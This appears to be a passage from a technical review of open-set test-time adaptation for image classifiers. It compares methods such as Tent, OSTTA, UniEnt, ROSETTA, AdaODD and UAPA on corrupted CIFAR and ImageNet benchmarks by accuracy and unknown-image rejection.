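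A side test did include unknown images, house numbers from SVHN-C, in the stream. The change in confidence separated them from correctly classified CIFAR-10-C images with an AUROC of 83.50%, compared with 50.83% for the adapted model's largest probability and 56.26% for its energy. This test left out misclassified known images, which makes it easier than the standard one. The source model's confidence would have been a useful comparison, since it reaches an AUROC of 77.89% in the standard test, which includes the misclassified images.

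The argument is also weaker for unknown classes than for mistakes, because similar unknown images, such as house numbers, can form their own crowd.

### Fifty rounds without a reset

In 2023, Lee and colleagues ran their main test for fifty rounds, each covering all fifteen corruptions. The table gives the error on CIFAR-10-C in percent, with SVHN-C as the unknown data.

| Method | Without unknown images | With unknown images |
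|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.27 | 18.27 |
| New statistics only | 14.49 | 15.73 |
| Tent | 45.84 | 85.22 |
| Tent with OSTTA's filter | 14.10 | 15.77 |
| SWR | 10.21 | 90.55 |
| SWR with OSTTA's filter | 10.12 | 72.58 |

Tent deteriorated even without unknown images and nearly collapsed with them. The filter prevented this, but with unknown images in the stream, Tent with the filter ended up no better than new statistics alone. Averaged over CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and Tiny-ImageNet-C, its error was 40.49%, against 40.47% for new statistics alone. After a single round, its error had been lower, at 39.29% against 40.47%, but this early benefit disappeared over the long run. OSTTA's loss also includes the marginal-entropy term, which Tent's original loss lacks, so the filter may not be the only reason Tent didn't collapse.

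SWR updates all the network's parameters, especially those most sensitive to the shift. It had the lowest error without unknown images, but when they were included, its error was still 72.58% after filtering. The number of updated parameters can't fully explain this, because when Lee and colleagues applied plain entropy minimization to all parameters, the filter reduced the error from 89.26% to 23.98%.

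The paper also tests the filter with logits instead of probabilities. The error was 33.46% on CIFAR-10-C without unknown images and 72.08% on CIFAR-100-C, far worse than Tent's 42.34% without any filter. The paper's explanation is that logits rise for both right and wrong predictions, which fits the finding that entropy minimization lengthens the feature vectors of all images.

### How many unknown images get through

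Li and Shelhamer tested each method's filter as a rejection rule on CIFAR-10-C with SVHN-C, counting an image as rejected if the filter would drop it. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures. The share of correctly classified known images that pass the filter is the known-class accuracy divided by the method's accuracy when it accepts every image.

| Filter | Known-class accuracy | Rejection accuracy | Correctly classified known images that pass | Unknown images that pass |
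|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEnt | 68.50% | 77.04% | 81% | 23% |
| SoTTA | 61.39% | 68.02% | 71% | 32% |
| OSTTA | 51.98% | 52.61% | 61% | 47% |
| SAR | 81.94% | 8.96% | 96% | 91% |

UniEnt's filter, which compares images with typical features of each known class, best separates known from unknown images. SAR's filter lets nearly all images through because its entropy threshold is poorly set. With the best entropy threshold, the same method reached 66.08% known-class accuracy and 78.50% rejection accuracy. The test covers only SAR's entropy step, so it doesn't show how many unknown images SAR's gradient check would have stopped.

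OSTTA's filter does only a little better than chance here, whereas its own paper reports an AUROC of 83.50%. One likely reason is that Li and Shelhamer reset the model after each corruption, so it had little time to move away from its source state. The change in confidence becomes more informative as the model moves further from that state. They also describe the rule as dropping an image if confidence in it falls after the model updates on it. If they implemented it that way, they tested a different rule from OSTTA's, which compares the adapted model's confidence with the source model's.

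SoTTA filters inputs with a threshold on the largest probability, and its mixed accuracy was 64.71%. Yet the best threshold on the largest probability gave the same method only 56.74%. If both figures came from the same predictions, the best threshold should score at least as high as SoTTA's own. The figures may come from different moments in the adaptation.

A filter that lets through many unknown images doesn't necessarily lead to poor rejection. SAR let the most through, but its AUROC on this pair was 80.91%, compared with 74.48% for OSTTA and 68.13% for SoTTA. How the model learns from the images that pass also seems to matter.

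Better thresholds would help only to a limited extent. *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* used the true labels to find the threshold on each score that sorted the most images correctly into known and unknown. A real system would not have those labels, so the results are an upper limit for a single threshold on each score.

| Score | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C |
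|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, best threshold | 75.98% | 70.15% | 59.90% | 67.08% |
| Energy, best threshold | 75.43% | 68.79% | 60.54% | 65.42% |

If half the images are unknown, guessing would sort 50% correctly. The ImageNet-C figures look high next to the source model's AUROC of 49.63% in the same paper's experiments. They would be easier to explain if known images outnumbered unknown ones, because accepting almost every image as known would then sort most of them correctly.

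### Dropping misclassified images

These tests may underrate filters, which are meant to choose training images. If the model mistakes a cat for an airplane, entropy minimization would reinforce the error, so a good filter should drop the image even though cats are a known class.

The objection applies to the ROSETTA paper, which counts every dropped known image as a sorting error. It doesn't affect the known-class accuracies that Li and Shelhamer report, because those count a misclassified image as an error whether the filter keeps it or drops it. On CIFAR-10-C, the source model in the ROSETTA paper misclassifies 18.27% of the known images, or about 9% of all images in an even mix of known and unknown. The best entropy threshold missorts 24% of all images, so even if it dropped every misclassified known image, at least 15 points of real sorting errors would remain. On ImageNet-C, the misclassified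 known images make up about 36% of all images, so they could in principle account for all of the 33% that the threshold missorts.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues supports the objection more directly. They adapted a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel, to three collections of street scenes in turn. They gave one version of Tent a perfect filter for unknown classes by using the true labels to remove every pixel of those classes from the update. The scores are mean intersection over union, which measures how much the predicted and true areas of each class overlap.

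| Method | Cityscapes | BDD-100K | Mapillary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 46.73 | 29.59 | 35.69 | 37.34 |
| Tent without unknown pixels | 47.04 | 31.12 | 38.66 | 38.94 |
| Tent with OSTTA's filter | 46.76 | 30.55 | 43.42 | 40.24 |

On the first two collections, removing exactly the unknown pixels worked best. On the last, OSTTA's filter was almost five points better, presumably because it also removed many wrong predictions for known classes, and the effects of these errors build up over time. Finding mistakes can therefore matter more than finding unknown classes for accuracy over a long run. The experiment doesn't measure rejection, where the priorities may differ.

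Letting an unknown image through the filter also does more harm than dropping a useful known one. The unknown image makes the model more confident about something it should reject, while dropping a known image loses only one of many chances to learn. A training filter can therefore be strict, but SAR's entropy threshold errs toward letting unknown images through.

### Filtering with two versions of the model

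A filter can use the source model, which unknown images can't corrupt, or the adapting model, which has adapted to the current conditions. Lee, Lee and Lee compared the options on CIFAR-100-C with Textures-C. UniEnt's filter, which relies on the source model, misclassified more than half of the known images as unknown. A filter based on the adapting model's entropy did well for about 300 batches, the length of three corruptions, and then got much worse as its mistakes fed back into the model.

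Their third option was a running average of the adapting model's parameters θ. After each batch, the average becomes 0.999 times its old value plus 0.001 times θ. This average was more stable but responded slowly to new corruptions, because after the 100 batches of one corruption, only about 10% of it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) comes from those batches.

Primary-auxiliary filtering uses the adapting model as the primary filter and the running average as the auxiliary one. Both apply the limit of 0.4 log C to a randomly cropped or flipped version of the image.

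| Adapting model | Running average | Effect on the update |
|---|---|---|
| Below the limit | Below the limit | Lower the entropy, with a large weight |
| Below the limit | Above the limit | Lower the entropy, with a small weight |
| Above the limit | Below the limit | Ignore the image |
| Above the limit | Above the limit | Raise the entropy |

The weight is exp(0.4 log C − H), where C is the number of classes and H is the entropy under the running average. With ten classes, it is about 2.1 for an entropy of 0.2 and 0.56 for an entropy of 1.5. The method makes the adapting model less confident about an image only when the two models agree, because doing so by mistake would push a known image toward rejection.

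Lee, Lee and Lee add a separate step for classification. They combine the logits of the source model, the adapting model and the running average, giving slightly more weight to whichever is most confident. For example, confidences of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7 give weights of 0.31, 0.35 and 0.33, so the result is close to a plain average. For rejection, they use only the adapting model's energy.

They tested the parts on CIFAR-100-C with SVHN-C, without resets.

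| Version | Known-class accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20.76% | 67.69% |
| Primary filter only | 26.27% | 82.98% |
| Auxiliary filter only | 55.83% | 97.11% |
| Both filters | 58.27% | 97.61% |
| Both filters and combined prediction | 62.59% | 97.61% |

The running average accounts for most of the improvement, and the adapting model adds only 2.4 points of accuracy and half a point of AUROC. The filters are only partly responsible for the high AUROC, because the method also raises the entropy of the images that fail them. The method still does this with only the primary filter, but its accuracy is then less than half as high, so the choice of images clearly matters. The combined prediction raises accuracy by another 4.3 points and, as expected, leaves AUROC unchanged.

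### A memory instead of weight updates

*Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdaODD, a detector that never changes the model's weights, so unknown images can't damage them. It adapts only a memory of feature vectors, which initially contains the features of all the training images. AdaODD therefore needs the training data, or at least its features, which most test-time adaptation methods don't need.

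For each test image, AdaODD takes these steps:

1. It computes the image's feature vector with the unchanged network and scales it to length 1.
2. It finds the k nearest vectors in the memory (50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet).
3. It computes the score S = −(1/k) Σ dᵢsᵢ, where dᵢ is the distance to neighbor i and sᵢ that neighbor's weight.
4. It rejects the image if S is below a threshold λ, which it sets so that 95% of known images pass.
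5. If the decision is clear enough, it adds the vector to the memory, with a weight of 1 for an accepted image and a larger weight κ for a rejected one.

The larger weight keeps resemblance to one unknown image from raising the score of another. Suppose k is 1, λ is −1 and κ is 5, the value for CIFAR-10. An unknown image at a distance of 0.9 from the nearest training image has a score of −0.9, so AdaODD accepts it. If the memory already holds a similar rejected image at a distance of 0.5, the score is −0.5 × 5 = −2.5, and AdaODD rejects the new image. With a weight of 1, the resemblance would have raised the score from −0.9 to −0.5.

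The gains on clean images were large. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the average FPR95 over five unknown datasets was 7.24%, compared with 30.77% for the same kind of detector with a fixed memory. On ImageNet, it was 15.97%, compared with 53.97%. After adaptation, the detector still accepted 93.1% of known ImageNet images, down from 95%. The results barely changed when Zhang and colleagues mixed known CIFAR-10 images into the stream.

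The method still depends on a filter to select which images to store as unknown. Zhang and colleagues show how this can fail, using a different score that compares an image's distances to known and unknown examples. With truly unknown examples, the score had an average AUROC of 99.77%. With examples selected from low-confidence images instead, the AUROC was 1.82%, meaning that the score ranked almost every pair of known and unknown images in the wrong order.

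They also claim that covariate shift has relatively little effect on detection. As evidence, they mixed unknown images with CIFAR-10 images corrupted by Gaussian noise. With SVHN as the unknown data, FPR95 was 2.17% without noise, 2.14% under the mildest noise and 2.17% under the strongest. Results were similarly stable for the other three unknown datasets.

This is weak support for a general claim. It covers one corruption and one known dataset, and Zhang and colleagues call for more research. The metric may also miss the main risk, which is that the detector rejects noisy known images. In their test of mixed streams, they set the threshold on clean training images. If they did the same here, the reported figure counts only the unknown images that the detector accepted, and it would stay low even if the detector rejected most of the noisy known images. Source-model filters reject many known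 images in the open-set experiments, which suggests that this risk is real.

### Classifying with one model and rejecting with another

By the same principle, the adapted model could predict the class while an unchanged copy of the source model is used to decide whether to reject the image. Known-class accuracy without rejection would then equal the adapted model's, and AUROC would equal the source model's, however much adaptation distorts the adapted model's confidence.

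OSTTA's filter requires a second forward pass. Lee and colleagues measured 26.62 milliseconds for Tent with the filter and 18.38 without it, while memory use rose only from 556 to 565 megabytes. Lee, Lee and Lee, however, found that OSTTA took more than twice as long as Tent.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the data. Based on the results Lee, Lee and Lee report for OSTTA, it would raise AUROC from 71.98% to 77.89% on CIFAR-10-C with SVHN-C, and from 61.73% to 71.55% on ImageNet-C with Textures-C. It would lower AUROC from 75.68% to 60.55% on CIFAR-100-C with SVHN-C, because the source model is the worse detector there.

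Several methods already run the source model during adaptation, but they use it differently. OSTTA and UniEnt use it to choose training images, and Lee, Lee and Lee use it to help classify images while the adapting model handles rejection. AdaODD comes closest, since an unchanged network supplies its rejection score, but its experiments measure only detection and don't pair that score with an adapted classifier.

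Separate accuracy and AUROC figures also don't show a drawback of rejecting images by the source model's confidence. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so a confidence threshold would reject many of the images that the source model misclassifies but the adapted model gets right, such as a car in fog.

A copy of the model that refreshes its normalization statistics but never updates its weights might be better for choosing which inputs to learn from, since refreshing the statistics alone raised AUROC on all four pairs of datasets compared earlier. The copy's rejection score would again depend on the other images in the batch, but errors in the weight updates could not affect it.

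## Training the model to be unsure about unknown inputs

A perfect filter would keep unknown images from harming the model, but the model would learn nothing from them, even though a house number in the stream could teach it what to reject. Gao and colleagues designed UniEnt to use such examples. It lowers the entropy of predictions on images that look known and raises it on images that look unknown, ideally until all the known classes are equally likely. An earlier method, *outlier exposure*, does something similar during ordinary training by teaching a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a separate collection of anomalous images. UniEnt has no such collection, so it has to find its examples in the test stream.

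### UniEnt and UniEnt+

UniEnt first sorts each batch into two groups:

1. The unchanged source model computes a feature vector for each image.
2. The filter computes the cosine of the angle between this vector and a prototype of each known class, and keeps the largest cosine. The prototypes are the weight vectors of the classifier's last layer, so the method doesn't need the training data.
3. It rescales these values so that the lowest in the batch becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
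4. It fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the rescaled values and takes the one with the higher mean to represent the known images.
5. It computes π(x), the probability that image x belongs to the known group, and sorts the image as known if π(x) is at least 0.5.

The loss is then

L = H_known − λ₁ H_unknown − λ₂ H(p̄),

where H_known and H_unknown are the average entropies of the predictions in the two groups, and H(p̄) is the marginal entropy of the whole batch.

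For an image classified as unknown, the minus sign before λ₁ reverses the direction in which Tent would change the logits. With λ₁ = 1, one such change would turn probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) into about (0.44, 0.33, 0.23).

Sorting creates a sharp boundary between images that hardly differ. Suppose the two normal distributions have means of 0.7 and 0.3, the same standard deviation of 0.15, and equal shares of the batch. An image with a value of 0.55 then has π = 0.71, and one with 0.45 has π = 0.29. UniEnt treats the first as certainly known and the second as certainly unknown. UniEnt+ weights each image by its probability instead:

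L = average of [π(x) − λ₁(1 − π(x))] H(p) over the batch − λ₂ H(p̄).

With λ₁ = 1, the brackets are +0.42 and −0.42 for the two images. But the main CIFAR-100-C results with Tent use λ₁ = 0.2, which gives +0.65 and +0.15, so UniEnt+ lowers the entropy of both. The bracket is negative only when π(x) is below λ₁/(1 + λ₁), which is one sixth here, so UniEnt+ makes the model less sure only about images that are very likely unknown.

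### What UniEnt adds to Tent

On CIFAR-10-C with SVHN-C as the unknown data, adding UniEnt to Tent raised accuracy from 79.38% to 84.31% and AUROC from 65.39% to 92.28%. FPR95 fell from 95.94% to 36.74%. UniEnt+ reached 84.03% accuracy and 93.18% AUROC.

Much of this improvement reverses harm that Tent caused. Compared with updating the normalization statistics alone, UniEnt improved AUROC by 12 points but accuracy by only 0.1 points. On ImageNet-C with ImageNet-O-C, UniEnt improved accuracy by 4.0 points over the same baseline but AUROC by only 0.4.

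UniEnt also makes long runs more reliable. After ten rounds of all fifteen corruptions without a reset, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 32.61% with Tent alone and 84.07% with Tent plus UniEnt. Between the first and tenth rounds, AUROC with UniEnt fell from 92.28% to 88.53% on CIFAR-10-C but rose from 89.28% to 90.62% on CIFAR-100-C.

UniEnt works less well with small batches, because its filter has to fit two distributions to each batch. On CIFAR-100-C, Tent with UniEnt had an OSCR of 55.17% with batches of 64 images but 31.47% with batches of 8. The score with batches of 8 was still far better than that of Tent alone, but about 7 points worse than that of new statistics alone.

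### What entropy maximization costs

UniEnt combines a filter with entropy maximization. To test how much each contributes, Gao and colleagues added the filter to three base methods, first alone and then with entropy maximization. Each cell gives accuracy and AUROC in percent, with SVHN-C as the unknown data.

| Base method and data | Filter only | Filter and entropy maximization |
|---|---|---|
| Tent, CIFAR-10-C | 85.04 / 81.80 | 84.31 / 92.28 |
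| EATA, CIFAR-10-C | 85.53 / 82.94 | 84.31 / 97.15 |
| OSTTA, CIFAR-10-C | 84.86 / 84.96 | 82.46 / 96.20 |
| Tent, CIFAR-100-C | 59.30 / 86.09 | 59.07 / 89.28 |
| EATA, CIFAR-100-C | 60.46 / 88.53 | 59.75 / 93.42 |
| OSTTA, CIFAR-100-C | 58.95 / 90.62 | 58.69 / 94.84 |

In all six cases, entropy maximization raised AUROC, by 3 to 14 points, and lowered accuracy, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. This trade-off is favorable, but it isn't visible when UniEnt is compared only with plain Tent.

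The weight of the term, λ₁, has little effect. On CIFAR-100-C with Tent, raising λ₁ from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered accuracy from 59.09% to 58.76% and raised AUROC from 89.11% to 89.95%. Results are much more sensitive to the marginal-entropy weight, λ₂. With OSTTA as the base method, the same increase in λ₂ lowered accuracy from 58.69% to 43.89% and AUROC from 94.84% to 91.19%.

The loss of accuracy is larger on a vision transformer. With DeiT-Base on ImageNet-C, adding UniEnt to Tent lowered accuracy from 62.85% to 58.81% and raised AUROC from 59.51% to 67.10%. Adding it to EATA lowered accuracy by 6.0 points and raised AUROC by 9.3. Tent alone had improved this transformer's accuracy, so there was no damage for UniEnt to reverse. These figures are for the whole UniEnt method, so some of the accuracy loss may come from its filter.

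### ROSETTA's objection

*Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* attributes the trade-off to errors in sorting images into known and unknown. No filter sorts them reliably, so UniEnt raises the entropy of some known images and lowers that of some unknown ones. For example, it may sort one image of a car in thick fog as known and a similar image as unknown. Training on the first image makes the model more sure about cars in fog, while training on the second makes it less sure, and both change the same parameters, γ and β.

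Unknown images can offset each other in the same way. UniEnt's filter let through about 23% of the house numbers in Li and Shelhamer's test, so out of every 100, about 23 would push the model toward confidence and 77 would push it away. If all the pushes were equally strong, the net effect would be the same as 54 images pushing the model away from confidence.

The clearest evidence for the objection comes from streams with no unknown images. The filter fits two distributions to every batch, so it can still classify known images as unknown. On these streams, adding UniEnt to Tent lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 2.6 points, to 83.26%. On ImageNet-C, UniEnt lowered Tent's accuracy from 45.93% to 44.48%, and UniEnt+ lowered it to 39.96%. But UniEnt raised accuracy by 3.5 points on Tiny-ImageNet-C, where Tent does badly even on known images alone.

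### Losses for angle and length

ROSETTA keeps UniEnt's division into two groups but changes what the model learns from each. For images in the known group, it adds an *angular loss*:

L_ang = average of (1 − cos(a(x), μ_c)),

where a(x) is the image's feature vector and μ_c the prototype of its predicted class c. The loss is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Making the feature vector longer doesn't change it. The prototypes start as the classifier's weight vectors and move slowly toward the features of the images in the known group. In each batch, a prototype becomes 0.995 times its old value plus 0.005 times the mean feature vector of the images assigned to its class.

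For images in the unknown group, ROSETTA uses a *feature-norm loss*, which is the average of ‖a(x)‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in the feature vector. Minimizing it shortens the vectors and so reduces the logits. The full loss is

L = H_known − β₁ H(p̄) + γ₁ L_ang + γ₂ L_norm,

where β₁, γ₁ and γ₂ are weights and not the parameters of the normalization layers.

ROSETTA replaces entropy maximization with a feature-norm loss. Its angular loss is meant to replace growth in feature length as the source of confidence. But ROSETTA also keeps entropy minimization, which causes that growth, so the angular loss adds a second source of confidence without removing the first.

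The norm loss could plausibly do less harm than entropy maximization to known images that end up in the wrong group. Entropy maximization can make a prediction less sure by shortening the feature vector or by turning it away from its class. Turning is riskier for classification, because it can also turn the features of similar known images, and the predicted class depends mainly on direction. However, the norm loss can also turn the vector as it shortens it. With non-negative features, a gradient step on the features themselves would subtract the same amount from each nonzero feature, so (4, 2) might become (3, 1), which is shorter but points in a slightly different direction.

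### Whether ROSETTA eases the conflict

The ROSETTA paper claims that its losses separate the two goals so that both can improve, but its ablation only partly supports this. Each cell again gives accuracy and AUROC in percent, with SVHN-C as the unknown data.

| Base method and data | Filter only | With angular loss | With angular and norm losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent, CIFAR-10-C | 85.04 / 81.80 | 85.66 / 85.63 | 84.34 / 93.75 |
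| Tent, CIFAR-100-C | 59.30 / 86.09 | 60.88 / 85.97 | 59.20 / 91.80 |
| EATA, CIFAR-10-C | 85.53 / 82.94 | 86.54 / 87.79 | 85.42 / 97.53 |
| EATA, CIFAR-100-C | 60.46 / 88.53 | 62.42 / 88.05 | 61.76 / 94.61 |

The angular loss raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.0 points with little or no drop in AUROC, which rose by about 4 or 5 points on CIFAR-10-C and fell by less than half a point on CIFAR-100-C.

The norm loss shows the same trade-off as entropy maximization. It raised AUROC by 6 to 10 points and lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 points. With Tent, it lowered accuracy more than entropy maximization did in Gao and colleagues' ablation (1.3 points against 0.7 on CIFAR-10-C, and 1.7 against 0.2 on CIFAR-100-C). With EATA, the two losses lowered accuracy by about the same amount. ROSETTA's slightly higher accuracy than UniEnt's therefore seems to come from the angular loss, not from a rejection loss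 that reduces accuracy less. Combining the angular loss with entropy maximization would test this directly, but the paper doesn't report that combination.

In another test in the paper, ROSETTA's accuracy held steady as the weight of the rejection losses rose from zero to its full value, while UniEnt's declined. But the test raised the weights of ROSETTA's two new losses together, so an accuracy gain from the angular loss could have masked a drop caused by the norm loss.

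In the main results, ROSETTA's lead with Tent as the base method is small. On CIFAR-10-C, it beat UniEnt by 0.03 points of accuracy and 1.5 points of AUROC. With OSTTA as the base, neither ROSETTA nor UniEnt+ was better on both measures. On CIFAR-10-C, ROSETTA had the higher accuracy (85.56% against 84.30%), but UniEnt+ had the higher AUROC (97.38% against 96.12%). On CIFAR-100-C, ROSETTA again had the higher accuracy (60.06% against 58.93%) and UniEnt+ the higher AUROC (95.42% against 93.06%).

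ROSETTA helps more when the stream contains no unknown images. On ImageNet-C, its accuracy was 46.99%, above Tent and UniEnt. On CIFAR-10-C, its accuracy was 84.01%, still 1.8 points below Tent and practically the same as UniEnt+.

None of these methods rejects unknown images well on ImageNet-C. ROSETTA's AUROC there was 57.35% with Tent, 60.37% with EATA and 57.70% with OSTTA, compared with 55.89% for new statistics alone.

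### Learning from some unknown images

UniEnt and ROSETTA both try to push unknown images away from the known classes. Rafi, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Learning from Unknown for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), argue that some unknown images are useful for learning the known classes. Their method, LU-OSTTA, gives images more or less weight instead of sorting them into two groups. It has three parts:

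- **An energy threshold for each class.** The method tracks the mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c of the energy of images assigned to class c. In this paper, energy is defined so that lower values mean more confidence. An image with energy E gets a weight of about exp(−γ(E − μ_c)/σ_c). With γ = 1, an image one standard deviation above the mean has a weight of 0.37, and one two standard deviations above has 0.14, so even an unlikely image still counts a little.
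- **Refined labels.** A running average of the adapting model acts as a teacher. Optimal transport, a way of matching two distributions at the lowest total cost, combines the predictions of teacher and model into new labels for training.
- **Prototype weights.** A contrastive loss pulls images toward source prototypes, with more weight for those that are already similar. This is how an unknown image can contribute to learning.

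The ablation on CIFAR-10-C with SVHN-C shows no trade-off.

| Parts in use | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.23% | 61.33% |
| Energy threshold | 82.27% | 79.93% |
| Refined labels | 74.34% | 76.14% |
| Energy threshold and refined labels | 83.45% | 95.61% |
| All three | 89.34% | 98.56% |

Both measures rise with each added part. If the results hold up, the conflict isn't inherent in open-set adaptation. Better labels and prototypes could plausibly help with both tasks, whereas entropy maximization and the norm loss target only rejection.

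The ablation shows that the prototype weights help, but it doesn't show that unknown images are responsible for the gain, because the weights also apply to known images. Applying the prototype loss only to images that truly belong to known classes would settle this. The loss also includes a term meant to prevent collapse, but the published formula for that term is the average entropy of individual predictions, which is Tent's loss and doesn't prevent collapse.

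The paper's baseline results are also hard to reconcile with earlier ones. It reports an AUROC of 95.45% for UniEnt on CIFAR-10-C, while Gao and colleagues reported 92.28% for UniEnt with Tent and 97.15% with EATA. Its FPR95 for UniEnt, 13.25%, is the same figure Gao and colleagues reported with EATA. For EATA alone on CIFAR-100-C, it reports an FPR95 of 94.88%, compared with 50.18% in Gao and colleagues' tests, although the AUROCs are similar.

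### Prototypes and uncertainty

Hu and colleagues return to entropy maximization. Their method, UAPA, keeps all three terms of UniEnt's loss but changes the filter and the treatment of features.

The filter adds two scores. One is 1 minus the largest cosine between the source model's features and the class prototypes, much as in UniEnt. The other measures how little evidence the adapting model's logits provide for any class. With C classes and logits h_c, it is

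U = C / Σ (softplus(h_c) + 1),

where softplus(h) = log(1 + exp(h)). With three classes, logits of (4, 0, 0) give 0.36 and logits of (1, 0, 0) give 0.53. Longer feature vectors tend to reduce U when they raise the leading logits, so the method rescales U within each batch to run from 0 to 1. It then takes a weighted average of the two scores and sorts an image as unknown if the result reaches a fixed threshold.

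UAPA also builds a new prototype for each class from the features of images in the known group and updates it every ten batches. A contrastive loss moves these features toward the prototype of their predicted class and away from the others. For images in the unknown group, UAPA not only spreads out the model's probabilities through entropy maximization but also moves the features away from the known classes by lowering their largest cosine similarity to any prototype.

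The ablation shows which of these changes matter. All rows use Tent as the base method and SVHN-C as the unknown data, and each cell gives accuracy and AUROC in percent.

| Version | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| UniEnt | 84.34 / 92.15 | 59.01 / 88.07 |
| UAPA with UniEnt's kind of filter | 84.45 / 95.67 | 59.20 / 92.30 |
| UAPA without the uncertainty score | 84.87 / 89.88 | 56.96 / 94.33 |
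| UAPA without the contrastive loss | 84.38 / 93.28 | 60.03 / 89.58 |
| Full UAPA | 84.53 / 96.18 | 60.14 / 93.26 |

The uncertainty score involves a trade-off between accuracy and AUROC, but its direction depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10-C, the score lowered accuracy by 0.3 points and raised AUROC by 6.3. On CIFAR-100-C, it raised accuracy by 3.2 points and lowered AUROC by 1.1. The contrastive loss improved AUROC by 3 to 4 points on both datasets without reducing accuracy. Like ROSETTA's angular loss, it acts on the direction of the features, which seems to improve rejection with less loss of accuracy than acting on confidence alone. Every version in the ablation includes entropy maximization, so that term's effect on accuracy within UAPA wasn't measured.

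UAPA averaged 70.18% OSCR on the two CIFAR benchmarks, 2.08 points above UniEnt, the next best method in the comparison. But UniEnt, ROSETTA and UAPA all used Tent as their base in that comparison. In its own paper, ROSETTA averaged 72.23% with EATA as the base, though with batches of 200 images instead of 100.

On Tiny-ImageNet-C, the reported gain of 1.28 points overstates UAPA's lead. It compares UAPA's average over two networks with EATA's, which is the second-best. On each network separately, UAPA beat its best competitor by only 0.35 points on ResNet-50 (over UniEnt and ROSETTA) and 0.39 points on a vision transformer (over EATA). Hu and colleagues used a single random seed, so differences this small could be due to chance.

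Their tests also cast doubt on ROSETTA's lead over UniEnt. On CIFAR-10-C, they measured an AUROC of 85.06% for ROSETTA, compared with 93.75% in its own paper, while their UniEnt result almost matched the original. Their ROSETTA figures (84.90% accuracy and 85.06% AUROC) are close to those of ROSETTA without the norm loss (85.66% and 85.63%), so the norm loss may have had too little weight in their tests. On Tiny-ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, ROSETTA had a higher AUROC than UniEnt (65.62% against 61.77%).

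### When the unknown images aren't house numbers

The largest AUROC gains in this section come from tests with house numbers, which look nothing like the CIFAR classes. Rafi and colleagues also tested UniEnt with Textures-C. On CIFAR-100-C, its AUROC was 73.43%, compared with 92.21% in their test with house numbers. On CIFAR-10-C, it was 84.43%, only 2 points above the unadapted model. UniEnt+ had a higher AUROC on CIFAR-10-C, 89.65%, but its accuracy was 80.45%, lower than both UniEnt (82.75%) and the unadapted model (82.46%).

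Hu and colleagues made the task even harder by splitting the CIFAR classes into eight known classes for every two unknown ones. UAPA had the best accuracy and AUROC, at 74.47% and 64.30%. UniEnt had 73.70% and 62.21%, and new statistics alone had 72.70% and 62.06%. UniEnt's AUROC advantage over new statistics was only 0.15 points here, compared with 12 points with house numbers on CIFAR-10-C. One likely reason is that unknown animals and vehicles have features similar to those of the known classes, so the filter sorts many of them as known and the model learns to be more confident about them.

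## Accuracy and rejection compared across adaptation methods

Most comparisons so far come from papers that introduce a method and test it against older ones. A method can score quite differently when another group tests it, as ROSETTA did in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Li and Shelhamer published a benchmark in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 that runs other groups' methods side by side. They conclude that adaptation methods can become accurate on known classes but worse at rejecting unknown ones. This is true of some methods on CIFAR-10-C, but most methods in their table reject unknown images better than the unadapted model does.

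### What the benchmark compares

Li and Shelhamer compare Tent, SAR, SoTTA, OSTTA, UniEnt and UniEnt+. The last three each extend another method, in this case Tent. They also test Tent and SAR with sigmoid outputs, and the unadapted model with and without sigmoid outputs, so their main tables have ten rows. They reset the model between corruptions on CIFAR-10-C but not on ImageNet-C. For results that depend on a threshold, they use one threshold per method across all fifteen corruptions.

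The paper seems to name the wrong network for CIFAR-10-C. It lists a WideResNet-28-10 with AugMix weights from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. But according to *TTA-CIFAR-100-AugMix-WRN40*, a model card for a copy of the CIFAR-100 version, that RobustBench entry is a WideResNet-40-2, a much smaller network. Gao and colleagues used a WideResNet-40-2 and reported 81.73% accuracy and 77.89% AUROC before adaptation, compared with Li and Shelhamer's 81.74% and 77.89%. Networks of such different sizes would hardly produce such similar results, so both papers almost certainly used the smaller one.

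Li and Shelhamer set their thresholds on entropy and on the largest probability, but they don't name the score they used for their AUROC figures. It was probably energy, which Gao and colleagues used, because the two papers' AUROC, FPR95 and OSCR for the unadapted model agree to within 0.01 points.

### Results on CIFAR-10-C

The table gives known-class accuracy and AUROC in percent. Accuracy is for a model that accepts every image.

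| Method | SVHN-C as unknown data | CIFAR-100-C as unknown data |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 81.74 / 77.89 | 81.74 / 77.61 |
| Tent | 85.26 / 70.02 | 87.23 / 77.02 |
| OSTTA | 85.13 / 74.48 | 86.71 / 77.61 |
| SoTTA | 86.28 / 68.13 | 86.67 / 77.65 |
| SAR | 85.46 / 80.91 | 86.77 / 80.25 |
| UniEnt | 84.64 / 87.22 | 85.61 / 81.50 |
| UniEnt+ | 84.45 / 87.43 | 85.51 / 81.42 |

When the unknown images are house numbers, SoTTA is the most accurate method but the worst at rejection, while UniEnt+ is the least accurate but the best at rejection. With CIFAR-100-C, Tent is the most accurate but has the lowest AUROC.

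Compared with the source model, though, adaptation usually helped with both goals. All eight adapted versions, including the two with sigmoid outputs, were more accurate. With house numbers as the unknown classes, five also had a higher AUROC, while Tent, OSTTA and SoTTA had a lower one. With CIFAR-100-C, only Tent had a lower AUROC than the source model, by 0.6 points. The conflict that Li and Shelhamer describe therefore appears mostly when adaptation methods are compared with each other, because the most accurate method is not the best at rejecting unknown classes.

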